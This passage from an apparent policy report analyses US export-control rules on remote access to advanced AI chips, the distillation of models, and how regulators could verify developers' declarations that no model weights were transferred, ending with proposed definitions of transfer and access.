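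An older test is based on the user's share of capacity. The bureau maintains that its rule on exports "for" Chinese companies already covers a data centre where such a company remotely uses more than half the computing power. The two tests catch different arrangements. A tenant with 600 of a data centre's 1,000 H200s has 60 percent of the capacity but only 9.5 million TPP. A tenant with 2,000 out of 10,000 has only 20 percent but 31.7 million TPP. If declarations gave only the share or only the TPP, regulators would miss one of these tenants.

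The bureau describes the majority-user test as a clarification of its 2023 licence requirement, and now advises companies that broke the rule to disclose the breach voluntarily. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's claims about earlier arrangements contestable. An exporter that certified in 2024 that it had shipped nothing "for" a Chinese company may have been thinking only of buyers. A form that specified whether "for" included remote users would have prevented the dispute.

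Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies when the rule came out must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, and applying by then isn't enough. This part of the rule refers to a "significant volume" of computing power without repeating the 12 million figure. WilmerHale think the bureau probably means the same threshold.

### Customers of customers

Chinese companies can also benefit from chips they never use. The bureau applies the licence requirement when a data centre's customer isn't Chinese but trains or helps to train a model for a Chinese company, or provides one to it. If a start-up in Singapore rented 1,000 H200s in Malaysia and supplied its model to a Chinese retailer, the rule would probably apply to the data centre.

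The November rule abolished the control on weights but restored a small part of it for models that depend on rented chips abroad. The meaning of "providing" a model is not obvious here. If it means handing over the weights, the restored control will affect few companies. If it also covers selling answers through an interface, a data centre would have to know whether any of its customers' customers were Chinese.

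The licence requirement depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, but the customer checks must also cover direct or indirect ownership or control. If a Chinese investor appoints most of the board of a Singaporean company that has no parent, the company might not need a licence under the headquarters test. But a data centre that left the company out of its answers would give the supplier an incomplete list. Holland & Knight read the rule as requiring companies to consider control as well as ownership when they identify a parent.

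### What exporters have to report

The rule's most detailed reports cover shipments. Chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the exporter reports every month. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists what these reports contain: the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional end users, the product, its total processing performance (TPP), the quantity and the date. An inspector could check nearly all of this against an invoice and a waybill.

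The reports don't cover what happens to the chips after delivery. Suppose an exporter delivers 5,000 H200s to an American cloud company in Malaysia in January and reports this on the first business day of February. In June the cloud company rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese customer. The cloud company needs a licence for this, because the rule has no exception for American operators, but no new report is due because nothing has been shipped. The January figures remain accurate, and the bureau will learn of the change only if the cloud company applies for the licence or somebody else tells the bureau.

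Exporters must warn recipients that a later change of use may need a licence. Requiring recipients to file a monthly return as well would be more useful. The return would give the largest number of chips that the account of each customer with a Chinese parent company could use at once. The operator's scheduling software, which assigns jobs to chips, already contains that number.

A data centre can avoid the licence requirement if the Chinese company uses the computing power only for a commercial recommender system, such as software that suggests products in an online shop. The arrangement must be reported to the bureau. But the same chips could train a language model at night, so the report is of little use unless an inspector can see the job logs.

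### Distillation

OpenAI has accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of distilling its models by training on their answers. Distillation doesn't require any weights to leave the United States, so an American developer could truthfully declare that it had transferred no model to China even if a Chinese company were distilling its model.

Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict it when the aim is to build a competitor. A company that distilled a rival's model without permission could declare, perhaps truthfully, that it had broken no law, and leave out that it had broken a contract.

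A regulator therefore has to decide whether distillation counts as a transfer or only as access before asking about it. If it counts as a transfer, an American hospital that trains a small model on a larger one's answers, with the developer's permission, has received a transfer too. If it counts only as access, the regulator will see a large customer account but won't learn that it was used to train a new model. It would be better for declarants to report distillation as a separate event and state on the form whether the original developer permitted it. They could then report the facts without conceding that they had broken a law or a contract.

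When one company distills another's model, neither sees the whole process. The original developer can see unusual patterns of questions, perhaps spread over thousands of accounts, but not what the customer does with the answers. The distilling company knows exactly what went into its training data, but has more reason to keep quiet about it.

The threshold should be an absolute amount rather than a share of the training data. Ten million answers of 1,000 tokens each total 10 billion tokens, less than 0.1 percent of a 15-trillion-token training set. A rule that exempted anything below 1 percent would miss them, even though answers chosen to teach particular skills can have an effect far out of proportion to their share. The rule should cover only answers that a company collected deliberately, because ordinary web pages now contain a lot of text written by AI.

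### Checking a claim of "no transfer"

Copying a model leaves very little physical trace. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fits on a portable drive. Copying it over a fast connection of 10 gigabits a second takes about 13 minutes. Satellites and electricity meters would not detect the transfer, and the original would be unchanged.

Network records can help reveal a transfer if the developer's normal traffic is small. A service that sends out 10 million answers a day, at 4 kilobytes each, sends 40 gigabytes, so a 1,000-gigabyte copy of the weights would equal 25 days of traffic. A service with a billion answers a day sends 4,000 gigabytes, and a thief who spread the copying over a month would add less than 1 percent to its traffic. Large developers would therefore need a separate, monitored connection for the machines that store the weights.

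Access logs record which employees and programs have opened the files. The developer controls these logs too, but it could send the regulator a cryptographic hash of each day's log so that the regulator could detect later edits. The logs still wouldn't show what happened to a copy after it left the developer's systems.

File fingerprints work well for identifying a declared copy. An inspector in Toronto could calculate the fingerprint of the bank's file to confirm that it was the version the developer had listed. Fingerprints are much less useful for finding undeclared copies, because changing a single weight or converting the file to another number format produces a completely different fingerprint. An inspector who could open a suspicious file would do better to compare the weights, since those of a lightly altered copy stay numerically close to the original's.

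The most practical measure is a register of authorised copies, listing each copy's holder, location, fingerprint, date and purpose. Recipients would file their own statements, including any further copies they had made and any new models they had trained from the weights. If a bank that had received a model listed a copy at a contractor in India unknown to the developer, the regulator would have found a discrepancy that neither company's records were likely to reveal on their own. Two companies could still agree to hide a copy, and a recipient's claim to have deleted its copy is almost impossible to confirm.

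A developer whose weights have been stolen can truthfully declare that it has transferred nothing. Developers should instead have to declare: "We have authorised the copies listed here and no others, and we know of no unauthorised copy." An inspector can check the list, but the rest of the declaration depends on what the developer knew, so the rules should also penalise misleading statements and require developers to report any theft they discover later.

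### A definition of transfer and a definition of access

A copy in a company's own data centre abroad should appear in the register, but calling it a transfer would mix up a change of place with a change of holder. A regulator that worries about the place can ask for a list of copies by country. With that separated out, and with distillation reported as its own event, a transfer could be defined as follows:

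A model has been transferred when its holder first lets a party outside its corporate group receive or download a copy of the weights, or of weights derived from them. This applies even if ownership does not change and the copy does not cross a border. Publishing the weights is a transfer to the public. The evidence of a transfer is the dated entry in the register of copies, the file's fingerprint and, except for publication, the recipient's statement.

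Access needs a separate definition that covers both models and chips:

A party has access once its account can get answers from a model, or run jobs on chips, that someone else still holds. The evidence is the contract, the operator's log of the account, the name of the customer's ultimate parent and, where the access is to chips, the most chips the account can use at once.
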